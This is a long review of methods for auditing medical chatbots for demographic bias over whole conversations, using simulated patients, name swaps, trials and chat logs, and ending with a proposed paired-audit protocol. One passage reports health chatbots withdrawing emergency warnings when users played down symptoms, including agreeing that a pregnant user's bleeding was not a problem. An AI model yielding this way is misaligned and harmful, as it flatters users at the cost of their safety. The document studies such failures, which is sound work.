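User A's fact sheet would list the chest pressure he gets when climbing stairs, his father's heart attack and the tablets he stopped taking. Researchers usually take such facts from exam questions or medical records. For *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) built 170 sheets from hospital records. Each sheet has 24 items, such as family history, current medicines and level of pain.

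Disclosure rules govern what the patient may say and when. *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital, instructs the patient to answer only the questions the doctor asks. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google system that trains medical models on simulated patients, uses more detailed rules. One of its patients is Wendi, a 33-year-old whose lips have swollen overnight without itching or hives. If the doctor asks about medicines, she says only that she takes a blood pressure pill, and she names it only if asked. Some common blood pressure drugs cause this kind of swelling, so the diagnosis may depend on that follow-up question. *ELICITED* (2026), a triage test, separates what the model can see at the start, what the patient can reveal, and what becomes available only later. It also records the turn in which each fact came out.

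These rules should settle in advance how the simulator interprets vague questions. If the model asks User A whether he has "any other health issues", the simulator has to decide whether that covers his father. Without a rule, it may decide one way for User A and the other way for User B.

The sheet also describes the patient's manner. Kyung and colleagues defined 37 personas by combining personality, language proficiency, memory for medical history and confusion. Simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default, so in *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) told theirs to push back and play down symptoms. They tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya, and had local experts compare the simulated users with real conversations. The chatbots recognized emergencies at first, but withdrew their warnings when users made light of the symptoms without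 adding any medical facts. One agreed with a pregnant user that her vaginal bleeding was not a problem. A simulated user that accepted all advice would not have exposed this, and it couldn't show whether User A's heartburn objection works better than User B's.

Researchers then check the answers against the sheet. Mohamed and colleagues put three candidate simulators through 100 conversations each with the same doctor model. Simulators were supposed to give the recorded fact if there was one, say "no" to a symptom the record didn't mention, and otherwise say they didn't know. Kyung and colleagues checked individual sentences, and four clinicians who interviewed their simulator rated it 3.89 out of 4 on average. Dermatologists who reviewed 180 of Johri and colleagues' conversations found almost no false answers to questions the case covered. About 6% of answers were incomplete or off the point,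 typically because the doctor model had asked several questions at once.

### Why models do worse when they have to ask

CRAFT-MD is now mainly of historical interest because it tested old models, but its design is still useful because it separates two reasons why a conversation might be harder than a written case. Johri and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same cases in four forms, with and without a list of four possible diagnoses.

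| What GPT-4 received | Correct, with four options | Correct, without options |
|---|---|---|
| Complete written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's first message only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Conversation rewritten as one paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |

With the options listed, GPT-4 scored 19.3 points lower in the conversation than on the written case. Rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised the score by 4.2 points, so the scattering of facts over many turns explains only about a fifth of the loss. The other 15.1 points were probably lost because the conversation left out facts that were in the written case. The test's design may account for some of that, because the researchers told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but written cases can also include what a doctor found on examination.

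*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* found a similar drop with neurosurgery exam questions. Newer models show it too. Mohamed and colleagues tested 15 models, and their accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower in a conversation than with a complete record. Kimi K2.5, the best of them, fell from 72% to 42%. On 60 hard cases, resident physicians who questioned the same simulated patient got 48% right, while five models averaged 27% and took more turns. The simulator could therefore supply more useful information than the models obtained.

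These drops show that models often fail to obtain the facts they need. Models could fail this way more often with one group than with another, but the drops alone are not evidence that they do.

### The same illness in different words

Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, tested whether the way patients speak affects the advice they get. Their AI decision aid interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. It matches each thing the patient mentions to a list of medical terms and passes only the top match to the part that chooses a drug. The researchers built 60 patients from US health records and ran 500 conversations, varying the same patients' health literacy, speech style and behavior. A patient with limited health literacy might mention "my morning pill", while a proficient one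 would say she takes 20 milligrams of fluoxetine a day.

A separate model judged that the simulator expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts accurately. The table covers the cooperative patients at each level of health literacy.

| Health literacy | Reading level (US school grade) | Concepts expressed accurately | Correct term ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3.6 | 98.4% | 47.6% |
| Functional | 7.6 | 98.2% | 69.6% |
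| Proficient | 11.9 | 98.7% | 81.9% |

The aid's recommendations were also worse with patients of limited literacy. It scored 0.48 with them and 0.73 with proficient patients, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing recommendations.

Patients whose statements were equally accurate could still give the aid unequal information. The judge accepted colloquial wording if it kept the core meaning, so "happy pills" could count as an accurate mention of Prozac. Neither the aid nor a human doctor could tell from that phrase which drug the patient was taking. The patients with limited literacy also expressed 12% fewer concepts than the proficient ones. Part of the gap therefore comes from what the simulator left out, although a good interviewer would have asked for the name of the pill.

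The judge may also have missed some errors. To test the checking, Shawon and colleagues replaced some facts with similar ones, such as diabetes with prediabetes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between two human annotators was 0.73 overall but only 0.30 on the altered facts. The judge's agreement with the annotators on those facts was 0.24. Instructions about the simulated patient's manner could also affect the facts. When the researchers told the simulator to be distracted, 10% of the concepts it expressed had no basis in the sheet, compared with 0.4% when it was cooperative.

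I would not call this literacy gap demographically conditioned behavior, at least on this evidence.

 The aid would probably miss "my morning pill" whoever typed it, so the cause is a failure to understand certain ways of speaking. It can still produce unequal care, because limited health literacy is more common among older people and those with less education or lower social status. Suppose that 40% of one group and 20% of another have limited literacy, and everyone else is proficient. The gap between the groups in correctly ranked terms would be:

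(0.40 − 0.20) × (81.9 − 47.6) = 6.9 points

A model that misunderstands vague answers should ask more follow-up questions, while a model that reacts to the user's demographic group should stop using that information. An auditor can tell which problem a model has by testing each user with both clear and vague wording. If vague wording makes the advice worse for every user, the problem is comprehension. Dialect should be tested separately because it is not a level of literacy. User A can describe his symptoms precisely in African American English, and giving every Black patient the "limited" style would build a stereotype into the test.

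Mohamed and colleagues found a similar effect of education. Models' diagnostic accuracy on the same records was 7 to 8 percentage points higher when the simulated patient spoke like someone with the highest level of education rather than the lowest.

Simulated patients may not talk like real ones, which is a reason to doubt all these results. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analyzed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, and developed a simulator that models medical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers then used five personas to test how four models judged urgency in 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded.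 Communication style could significantly change the urgency the models assigned. This is better evidence than Shawon and colleagues' that style matters in realistic conversations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of patients' race or sex.

### Keeping the task fixed while the user changes

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks in six fields. In the health task, the medical facts stay fixed while the simulated patients differ in traits such as willingness to disclose information. Each simulator follows a persona card that the model never sees, and a neutral patient with no card provides a baseline. The researchers check separately whether the simulator kept to its card and its facts.

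The health score measures how many of the required lines of inquiry the model covered, which is close to what an auditor needs to know about User A. Scores ranged from 39.7 out of 100 for GPT-6 Luna to 62.3 for MiniMax M3, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 59.0. Even recent models miss much of what they should ask. MiniMax M3 had the highest health score but came last on average across five of the fields, so skill at other tasks is a poor predictor of how thoroughly a model questions patients.

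All the patients with a given case share the same opening question and the same first reply from the model. This removes chance differences at the start, and it makes sense when the persona has not yet appeared in the conversation. It would be a mistake with User A, whose first message already shows his dialect, because sharing the reply would erase any difference in how the model first responded to him.

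*Evaluating Supportive LLM Behavior Over Multiple Turns across Demographics* (Star, 2026), a poster at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, took the user's words from real people instead. Star collected 172 posts by distressed people on Reddit forums for mothers, fathers, women, men and non-binary people. One model split each post into details, another chose which detail to send next, and a third offered support. An automated tool classified the tone of each side as positive, neutral or negative. The two sides' tones matched for 80.6% of mothers but only 45.7% of fathers.

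That gap is large, but it doesn't clearly show that the fathers got worse support. A hopeful reply to a despairing message counts as a mismatch, but it may be what the person needs. On a separate measure of empathy, replies to mothers and fathers scored almost the same, at 0.514 and 0.516. The mothers and fathers wrote different posts, so the difference could come from their problems or their wording. A better test would compare replies to matched versions of each post, with only the parent's sex changed.

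### When the simulator acts out a stereotype

Suppose an auditor writes "Black" on User A's sheet and "White" on User B's, and has a simulator play both men. The model under test asks both about their families equally often, but the simulator plays User A as more guarded, so User A mentions his father's heart attack in 60% of conversations and User B in 80%. In the earlier example of the missed question, the model made a referral 90% of the time when the conversation included this fact and 40% when it didn't. At those rates, it refers User A 70% of the time and User B 80%. This is the same 10-point gap as before, but it comes from how the simulator played the two men, since the model applied the same rule to both.

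The risk is easy to overlook because a patient's race is often listed with the other details on the sheet. Wendi's sheet gives her race as White, along with her home town, her job and scores for agreeableness and extraversion. Listing race this way may do no harm in training, but an auditor who changed only the word "White" could not assume that the simulator would play the rest of the part the same way. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), which gave simulated students names associated with different races and genders, warns that the model's answers could reflect stereotypes about those names.

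Simulators can also make the members of a group too alike. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared simulated and real people's answers to a questionnaire on distrust of the health care system. The simulated answers reproduced broad patterns by age and gender, but varied too little and avoided the extremes. Such a simulator would rarely produce a deeply distrustful patient who withholds an important fact, and it could make a modest difference between groups look like a trait that every member of a group shares.

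A realism test may not catch a simulator that stereotypes its patients. In *TRACER* (2026), which simulates customer service users, the guide for human graders says that a user's language should be broadly consistent with their age and education. Graders who follow such a guide may mark a stereotype as realistic. A more direct check is to ask both simulated patients the same questions in the same order and compare their answers. Because the questions are identical, any difference larger than the simulator's random variation must come from the simulator.

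### Three remedies and what they cost

The cleanest way to keep the simulator from stereotyping is to hide the patient's group from it. User A's sheet then omits race, and the test software adds the cue, for example as a name on the account. Dialect is harder to add because it affects every message. A second model could translate each reply into African American English without seeing the rest of the case, but it might stereotype too, so native speakers would have to check the translations.

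Hiding a simulated patient's demographic group makes the patient more generic, and a generic patient represents some people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people on online shopping tasks. The assistant's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real users by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels for White speakers of standard American English, and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American English. The same simulated users stood in for both groups, so they could not reproduce problems specific to one group.

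Another remedy is to fix the disclosures in advance. The auditor decides which questions prompt each fact and writes the answers, so the simulator only has to recognize the questions. User A and User B then reveal the same facts when the model asks the same questions. But real patients may say less to someone who seems cold or suspicious. With fixed disclosures, User A answers even when the model's tone would have made a real patient hold back, so the audit misses that harm.

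Auditors can also repeat the test with a different simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the user, the assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Mohamed and colleagues found a difference of no more than 2 points across three simulators on 100 cases, perhaps because their simulators had to keep strictly to a medical record. Swapping simulators sacrifices little realism, but agreement between them is not proof, since models trained on similar text may share a stereotype. A swap would be a useful check on Shawon and colleagues' results, because GPT-4.1 both played the patient and ran the decision aid. The model that judges the transcripts needs the same check. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), which varied both the answering and the judging model in simulated mental health cases, warns that a significant result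 may not generalize.

### How few studies isolate race or sex

Hardly any published studies change only a patient's race or sex and then follow a whole medical consultation. Johri and colleagues did not assess race because their cases lacked diversity, and Mohamed and colleagues deliberately avoided protected attributes. Kyung, Shawon, Matos and Deng and their colleagues focused on how patients communicate. Gourabathina and colleagues changed the patient's gender in conversations but scored only the final diagnosis.

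Most recent work on bias has tested models on written material rather than full consultations. In November 2026, Young and Matthews listed many earlier audits, which used written questions, patient records and cases. In one, demographic labels changed 20.3% of six models' answers to exam questions. Another covered 39 groups in 97 psychiatric training cases. No published experiment appears to show whether a model asks a patient like User A fewer questions than one like User B when the two differ only in race.

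## Evidence from real users

Records of real conversations could show whether a model questions people like User A less thoroughly, without relying on simulated patients. But nobody can rerun a real person's conversation in a different dialect. Researchers have either changed one detail of a real request and left out the rest of the conversation, or studied whole conversations without controlling who says what.

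### Swapping the name on a real request

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI took the first approach in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, using 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT subscribers made in late 2023 and early January 2024. They define first-person fairness as fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to people the chatbot might be used to evaluate, such as job applicants.

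ChatGPT can learn a user's name from its Memory feature or from Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. The researchers took the first message of a real chat and had the model answer it again as if the stored name were a different one, such as Melissa or Anthony. They used two random names per group, which gave four comparisons for each request. They tested only the first message because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

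The researchers had GPT-4o compare the replies, with personal information removed, so that people wouldn't have to read private chats. Human raters saw only examples from two public collections. GPT-4o read the request and both replies, then judged which would be a harmful stereotype: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man, the reverse, or neither. In an early version, the researchers told it which reply had gone to which group. It rated almost any difference as harmful, and often did so again when they switched the labels. They therefore hid the groups and asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

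The final score subtracts one kind of pair from the other:

harmful-stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share that reverse it

One request was for "ECE" projects, which the model interpreted as either education or engineering. If the model chose each meaning half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of pairs would have education for the woman and engineering for the man, a quarter would have the reverse, and the score would be zero. The score is a directional difference, except that a model determines which changes count.

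### What the name swaps found

On a random sample of requests, the rate for gender was below 0.1% for all six models tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when it was asked to write a story. The other five models, from GPT-4 Turbo to o1-preview, averaged under 1% on each of 66 tasks. Rates for race were lower than for gender in most areas. Travel was an exception, partly because a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

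These models are now obsolete, but the study is still informative about method. For GPT-4o mini, names stored in Memory produced roughly twice the rate of bias that names in Custom Instructions did. Outside researchers could imitate Custom Instructions through OpenAI's developer interface but could not reproduce Memory exactly, so an outside audit of the same model would probably have underestimated the bias. The researchers also tested four models before the last stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward preferred answers. The finished versions had rates 3 to 12 times lower.

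GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes agreed well with the average human rating (correlation 0.86). For comparisons with White names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and 0.34 for Hispanic names. The low rates for race are therefore less certain than those for gender.

Eloundou and colleagues also found no significant difference in quality, including accuracy and completeness, by gender or race. But they averaged quality over all kinds of requests, so a problem confined to questions about chest pain would hardly have changed the result. They also looked for subtler patterns and found that GPT-4o mini's replies to users with women's names used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs (50% would mean no difference). GPT-4o's judgments of simplicity matched people's only loosely, so users might not notice the difference.

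The name-swapping test would probably miss what happened to User A. If the model asked him about stress and asked User B about his father, a judge looking for stereotypes might consider both questions reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that swapping names can't detect bias related to writing style or topic, and User A's dialect would be in both copies of his message.

### The later version of the test

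OpenAI has since included a smaller version of this test in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of new models. The 2026 card for GPT-5.6 describes short conversations in which a user gives a name, the model uses it in a greeting, and the user makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o still judges the replies. The test has more than 600 requests, chosen because GPT-4o mini had often shown bias on them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the difference in normal use.

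Running the same test on each model makes it easier to notice if a new one is worse. But dividing by ten assumes that a new model's bias drops as much from difficult to ordinary requests as the old model's did, and requests that revealed bias in GPT-4o mini may not reveal the weaknesses of later models. The card's test compares only male and female names, so it doesn't measure racial bias. One of the conversation's two turns is only a greeting, so the model has no chance to ask one user fewer questions than another or to give in to one sooner.

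### Members of the public with set cases

A trial can record what people decide after a conversation with an AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what care they would seek and which conditions they suspected. Each person was randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

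Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right care about as often as people without a chatbot, but named relevant conditions less often. Part of the problem was that users left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message lacked necessary details, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those.

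The main article gives no results by race, age or class, and leaves a breakdown by sex to its supplement. A rough calculation shows what the trial could have detected. With n₁ and n₂ responses from two groups and a share p correct, the standard error of the gap is:

√(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

Participants in the three chatbot groups gave 1,800 responses and chose the right care in about 43% of them. If half the responses came from women and half from men, the standard error of the difference between them would be 2.3 points, and the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.5 points. To have the same chance, the gap would have to be about 11 points for one model alone, or about 17 points for an ethnic group that made up 4% of participants, even with all three models combined. These gaps are slightly too small because many people answered two scenarios.

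The design is still good for comparing groups because it assigned illnesses to participants at random. A larger trial could recruit equal numbers from each group. Researchers would then need to examine the transcripts, since a gap between groups might come from how people described the case or from how the model answered them.

### Patients with their own symptoms

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. The four versions designed to draw out more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Questioning therefore improves accuracy with real patients as well as simulated ones. Random assignment could also have shown whether a thorough interview helps some groups more than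 others.

The trial couldn't answer that question for race because its demographic data came from Fitbit profiles, which didn't include ethnicity or education. A companion survey of 1,509 people with a diagnosis recorded both, but they filled in a form, and the researchers rewrote their answers as a chat. Follow-up was also sparse. Of 40,000 people who enrolled, 1,228 both completed a conversation and reported a clinician's diagnosis that the researchers could compare with the chatbot's. Women were 68% of those who completed a conversation and 77% of those who also reported a diagnosis, although the researchers found that demographics predicted reporting only weakly.

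Researchers running clinic studies can check patients' records afterward, but these studies are small. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's medical system AMIE before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Even if half the patients were women, a study of this size could reliably detect a difference in accuracy between men and women only if it were about 17 percentage points or more. Patients needed English as their primary language, an account they used on the clinic's online portal and a device other than a phone. These rules probably excluded many people who would be affected by language or class bias.

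Some studies compare user satisfaction across demographic groups. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) found no significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity in how people rated a depression-screening chatbot's sensitivity or helpfulness. These ratings are weak evidence that the groups received equal advice, because users can't tell whether the model asked other people questions it didn't ask them.

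### Why chat logs are hard to compare

Ordinary chat logs contain more conversations than any trial, and the cases come from users rather than researchers. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who reported their own age and gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies in 15,555 health conversations and flagged a high-risk reply, such as unsafe advice about a dose, in 21% to 26% of them, depending on the country.

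The type of question mattered most. Conversations about symptoms were high-risk 33% to 40% of the time, and those seeking general health information only 8% to 12%. Women asked about symptoms more often in three of the countries. In Pakistan, symptoms accounted for 24.0% of women's health conversations and 14.8% of men's. Suppose the risk is 40% for symptom questions and 10% for general ones, whoever asks, and that men ask general questions instead of the extra symptom questions. Women's conversations would then be riskier by:

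(24.0 − 14.8) × (0.40 − 0.10) = 2.8 points

Groups may receive different answers because they ask about different topics, even if the model treats everyone alike. Differences in topic can also hide bias, if a group that receives worse answers to comparable questions tends to ask safer ones.

Overall, women's and men's conversations were about equally risky in India, Brazil and Pakistan. In Nigeria, 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. Nigerian women asked about a child or other dependent in 11% of conversations, compared with 1% for men. Even if every such conversation were high-risk and no others were, that would account for only 10 points of the 17.7-point gap. The rest could be due to other differences in topic, a few heavy users or the model's treatment of women, but the logs aren't enough to determine which.

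What people disclose also varies by demographic group. Research cited in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found that women often share detailed context about reproductive health, while older adults mention both their own limitations and their caregiving. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Gemini re-rate the replies with a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier chats, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 points. People aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely as those aged 18 to 25 to have a conversation move into the high-risk category. The researchers attribute this to the conditions and medicines that older users had mentioned, not to worse treatment by the model. This is plausible, because advice to fast is more dangerous for someone with an ulcer. But a model that ignores an ulcer the user has mentioned has still given bad advice, and older users would bear more of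 the harm.

Finally, users end their conversations at different points. *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on real patients' questions and follow-ups from a Reddit medical forum. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third question, so a group that asks more follow-up questions could receive more wrong answers even if the model is unbiased. Early exits can also hide bias. If the model is dismissive to one group and those users give up, an auditor who looks only at conversations that reached the fifth turn would miss them.

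### What matching on the first message can fix

An auditor with access to logs might pair Black and White users whose first messages describe the same chest pain. This removes most differences in topic and initial symptoms. Both users in a pair also need to have used the same model, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the high-risk share rose with each major ChatGPT version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. If the first replies then differ consistently, the likely causes are the users' wording and other information the model had about them, such as a name or memory.

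A difference between two users' conversations is weak evidence of demographic conditioning, because the model may respond inconsistently to similar messages. In Bean and colleagues' trial, two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The auditor also has to decide how closely the wording must match. Requiring nearly identical messages excludes everyone who writes like User A, but looser matching may pair messages that differ in clarity or in how worried they sound.

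Matching can't control for facts that users haven't mentioned. One man's father may have died of a heart attack while the other's is alive, so different advice in the fifth turn could be right for both men. Matching on later messages as well wouldn't solve this, because it would discard the conversations in which the model failed to ask about such facts. Matching therefore works best for the first reply, which a name swap can test with less confounding.

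### Missing demographics and limited access

Most services don't know their users' race, so an auditor may be tempted to infer it. Errors in the inference shrink the measured gap. If two groups are the same size and the inference is right with probability a for each, then, provided the errors have nothing to do with how the model treats people:

measured gap = true gap × (2a − 1)

If an auditor infers users' demographics with 80% accuracy, and the errors are unrelated to how the AI responds, a true gap of 10 points looks like 6. But the errors often are related. An auditor who infers race from dialect will count Black users who write standard English as White, and will measure the effect of dialect instead of race. Accuracy may also be much lower than 80%. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a large model could not infer ethnicity from real chats better than always guessing the largest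 group, which suggests this.

Inferring demographics also reduces privacy, because it adds a record of race to the health questions of people who chose not to state it. Asking volunteers for their demographics avoids this problem. So does assigning names artificially, which meant that Eloundou and colleagues never needed to know who had sent a request.

Outsiders still can't check that study fully, because the requests are private. Donated logs offer an alternative that doesn't depend on the company. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's volunteers exported their own histories, and a program on their computers removed names and other identifying details before upload. This protects the donors but also removes a cue that an auditor might want to study. The volunteers came from an online work platform and were mostly young men in India and Pakistan, so they don't represent all users. Breda and colleagues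 plan to share their conversations with qualified researchers after removing identifying details, but those records have no ethnicity data.

### Whether people act on the advice

Two groups can receive the same advice but end up with different care. Suppose the model tells 90% of each group to go to the emergency department, and 80% of one group but 60% of the other follow that advice. Then 72% of the first group and 54% of the second go, and comparing the model's recommendations would not reveal this 18-point gap. The cause might be cost, transport or past experience with hospitals, but the model might also have explained the danger more clearly or more warmly to one group.

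People often fail to use what a chatbot tells them. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants named one in barely a third of their answers. The participants worked through invented cases, without the fear or expense of a real emergency. Brodeur and colleagues came closer to measuring real outcomes by checking patients' records eight weeks after their appointments. Chat logs usually end before anyone knows whether the user went to a doctor.

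Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real users. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o, the simulated users chose the right care 57% of the time, compared with about 43% for people. The simulated users also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten were right or all ten were wrong. Their scores were only weakly related to those of real people consulting the same models.

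## How to run a paired audit of a long conversation

There is no finished protocol for auditing a whole consultation, but an auditor can combine parts that researchers have tried separately. The example throughout is the pair of eight-turn conversations about chest pain that User A and User B have with the same model. All figures about the two men are hypothetical.

### Write the case and ask clinicians to check it

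The auditor starts with one fact sheet for both men. It contains the opening complaint and two facts that neither man mentions unless the model asks: his father's fatal heart attack and the blood pressure tablets he stopped taking. It also includes answers to other questions the model might ask, such as where the pain is, whether it spreads, and whether breathing, posture or food affects it. *Focused Chest Pain Assessment for Early Detection of Acute Coronary Syndrome* used similar questions with patients. For each fact, the sheet lists the questions that should prompt the man to reveal it. It also includes an objection for the seventh turn, when each man suggests that the pain is probably heartburn.

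One case is not enough, no matter how many times the auditor runs it. Young and Matthews used six cases in the first part of their pain study. With six cases, a test that treats each case as one observation cannot produce a p-value below 0.031, which is too high to be significant after correction for seven comparisons. So the auditor might write 200 versions of the chest pain case that differ in age, job, other symptoms and severity.

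Clinicians then read each version without the demographic cue. They write down which levels of urgency they would accept and which questions a careful doctor would ask. After that, they learn the cue and decide whether it should change their answers, which it shouldn't for two men who differ only in dialect.

Sex and age are harder to audit because a difference in advice may be medically justified. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Chest pain may extend outside the chest* (2021), chest pain is the most frequent symptom of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a similar emergency) in both sexes, but women may be more likely to also have nausea and shortness of breath. *Symptoms of Infarction in Women*, which pooled 15 studies, found that women with a suspected attack were 1.4 times as likely as men to have nausea or vomiting. According to *The 2021 AHA/ACC Guideline for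 the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain*, the US guideline therefore recommends paying special attention to such symptoms when taking a woman's history. If User B were a woman, the auditor should have both patients report the same nausea and should not count an extra question to her about it as bias.

This review can be difficult to arrange. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a geriatrician check four draft ranges of acceptable decisions, but two were outside her specialty, and the researchers did not treat any of the four as clinically validated. For chest pain, the auditor needs at least two reviewers from emergency medicine or primary care, so that any disagreement between them is visible.

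### Choose several cues for each group

Dialect is the main cue for User A. Several native speakers of African American English should write his messages as they would type them to a chatbot, and several people should write User B's in standard English. With only one writer per group, a personal habit could look like an effect of dialect. Young and Matthews dealt with the same problem for names by rotating ten first names per group across the Q-Pain cases.

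The auditor also needs a third user as a paraphrase control. This user's messages reword User B's in standard English and differ from them about as much as User A's do.

A name in the product's memory and a stated race are useful secondary cues. Each needs its own pairs and a separate result. Names also suggest class. When Morla and colleagues checked what the names they used conveyed, impressions of social status varied with impressions of race.

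### Fix the outcomes before the first run

A long conversation has so many things to compare that some difference will almost certainly turn up. The auditor should therefore write down in advance which outcomes to compare and how to score them.

| Outcome | Scoring rule for the chest pain case |
|---|---|
| Final urgency | Does the last reply tell him to get emergency care today? |
| Key questions | Does the model ask about family history, and about medicines, before the seventh turn? |
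| Options offered | Does it mention an electrocardiogram, and a cardiologist? |
| First referral | Has it told him to get emergency care by turn 2, 4, 6 or 8? |
| Yielding | Does an earlier emergency warning survive the heartburn objection? |

The audit needs one primary outcome, and final urgency is the best choice here. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that overly mild advice can delay life-saving treatment, while overly urgent advice mostly leads to unnecessary care.

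The analysis code should also be ready before the results are. While Young and Matthews were still collecting data, one of their corrected p-values fell from 0.064 to 0.044, below the usual significance threshold, although its data had not changed. Their program drew random numbers for every comparison from one stream, so adding a new model altered the results for the other models. They fixed the program and disclosed the change. An auditor can catch such problems earlier by running the code on made-up data.

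### Two effects to measure

The whole-conversation effect is the difference in outcome when each man has his own conversation from start to finish:

whole-conversation effect = P(emergency referral for User A) − P(emergency referral for User B)

Here P is the probability across all versions of the case. The effect includes everything that happened earlier in the conversation, such as a question the model asked only one user in the pair.

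The same-history effect isolates one reply. The auditor copies a conversation up to turn t, changes only the cue, and compares the model's next reply:

same-history effect at turn t = P(outcome | same history, User A's cue) − P(outcome | same history, User B's cue)

For example, the auditor makes two copies of the first three turns of one of User B's conversations. In one copy, the auditor rewrites User B's messages in African American English, keeping their content the same and the model's replies word for word. The auditor then adds the same fourth message to both copies, in the matching dialect, and checks whether the model asks about family history. Each run needs only one new reply, so the auditor can easily repeat it 20 times per copy.

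The two effects can differ widely. Suppose the model asks User B about his father more often than it asks User A in the second turn, but treats the men identically from then on. The whole-conversation effect and the same-history effect at turn 2 could both be large. At turn 8, however, both copies would contain the same facts, so the same-history effect would be zero, and an auditor who tested only the last reply this way would find no difference.

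*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) draws a similar distinction between direct discrimination and discrimination through another variable, which may or may not justify it. The two men have the same fact sheet, and each would answer if the model asked. So if the model knows less about User A because it asked him fewer questions, the missing facts do not justify the milder advice.

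The same-history effect also depends on whose history the auditor copies. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) swapped histories between models in cases where one model had passed a test of following a user's changing needs and another had failed. The failing model passed 62.5% of the time when given the passing model's earlier conversation, and the passing model failed 60.4% of the time when given the failing model's. Models given their own earlier conversations got the same verdict again. Similarly, a history from User B may already contain the good questions that User A never got, so the auditor should copy histories from both men and report the results separately.

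In a system with memory, replies from earlier conversations can also affect today's advice. Suppose the model told User A last month that his chest pain was probably stress. That reply could influence the model through a stored note, or because User A now describes the pain as stress himself. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates these two routes for factual errors. It gives a correct or a wrong reply to the memory system and, independently, to the program that writes the user's next question, which makes four combinations. An auditor could do the same with the replies that User A and User B received last month.

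### What fixed scripts and adaptive users measure

Measuring the whole-conversation effect takes adaptive users, because a fixed script leaves out any harm from a missed question.

| Design | What stays the same for both users | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive users | Facts and disclosure rules | Whole-conversation effect | Which turn caused the difference |
| Fixed script | Content of every user message | Effect if users never react to the model | Harm from questions the model fails to ask |
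| Copied history | Everything before the next reply except the cue | Same-history effect at that turn | Differences that built up earlier |

A script that states every fact on schedule can also make the task easier. On 200 matched tests in *TurnFlow*, models passed 43.5% of the time when a program disclosed the facts at fixed points, and 36.5% when a simulated user reacted to the replies.

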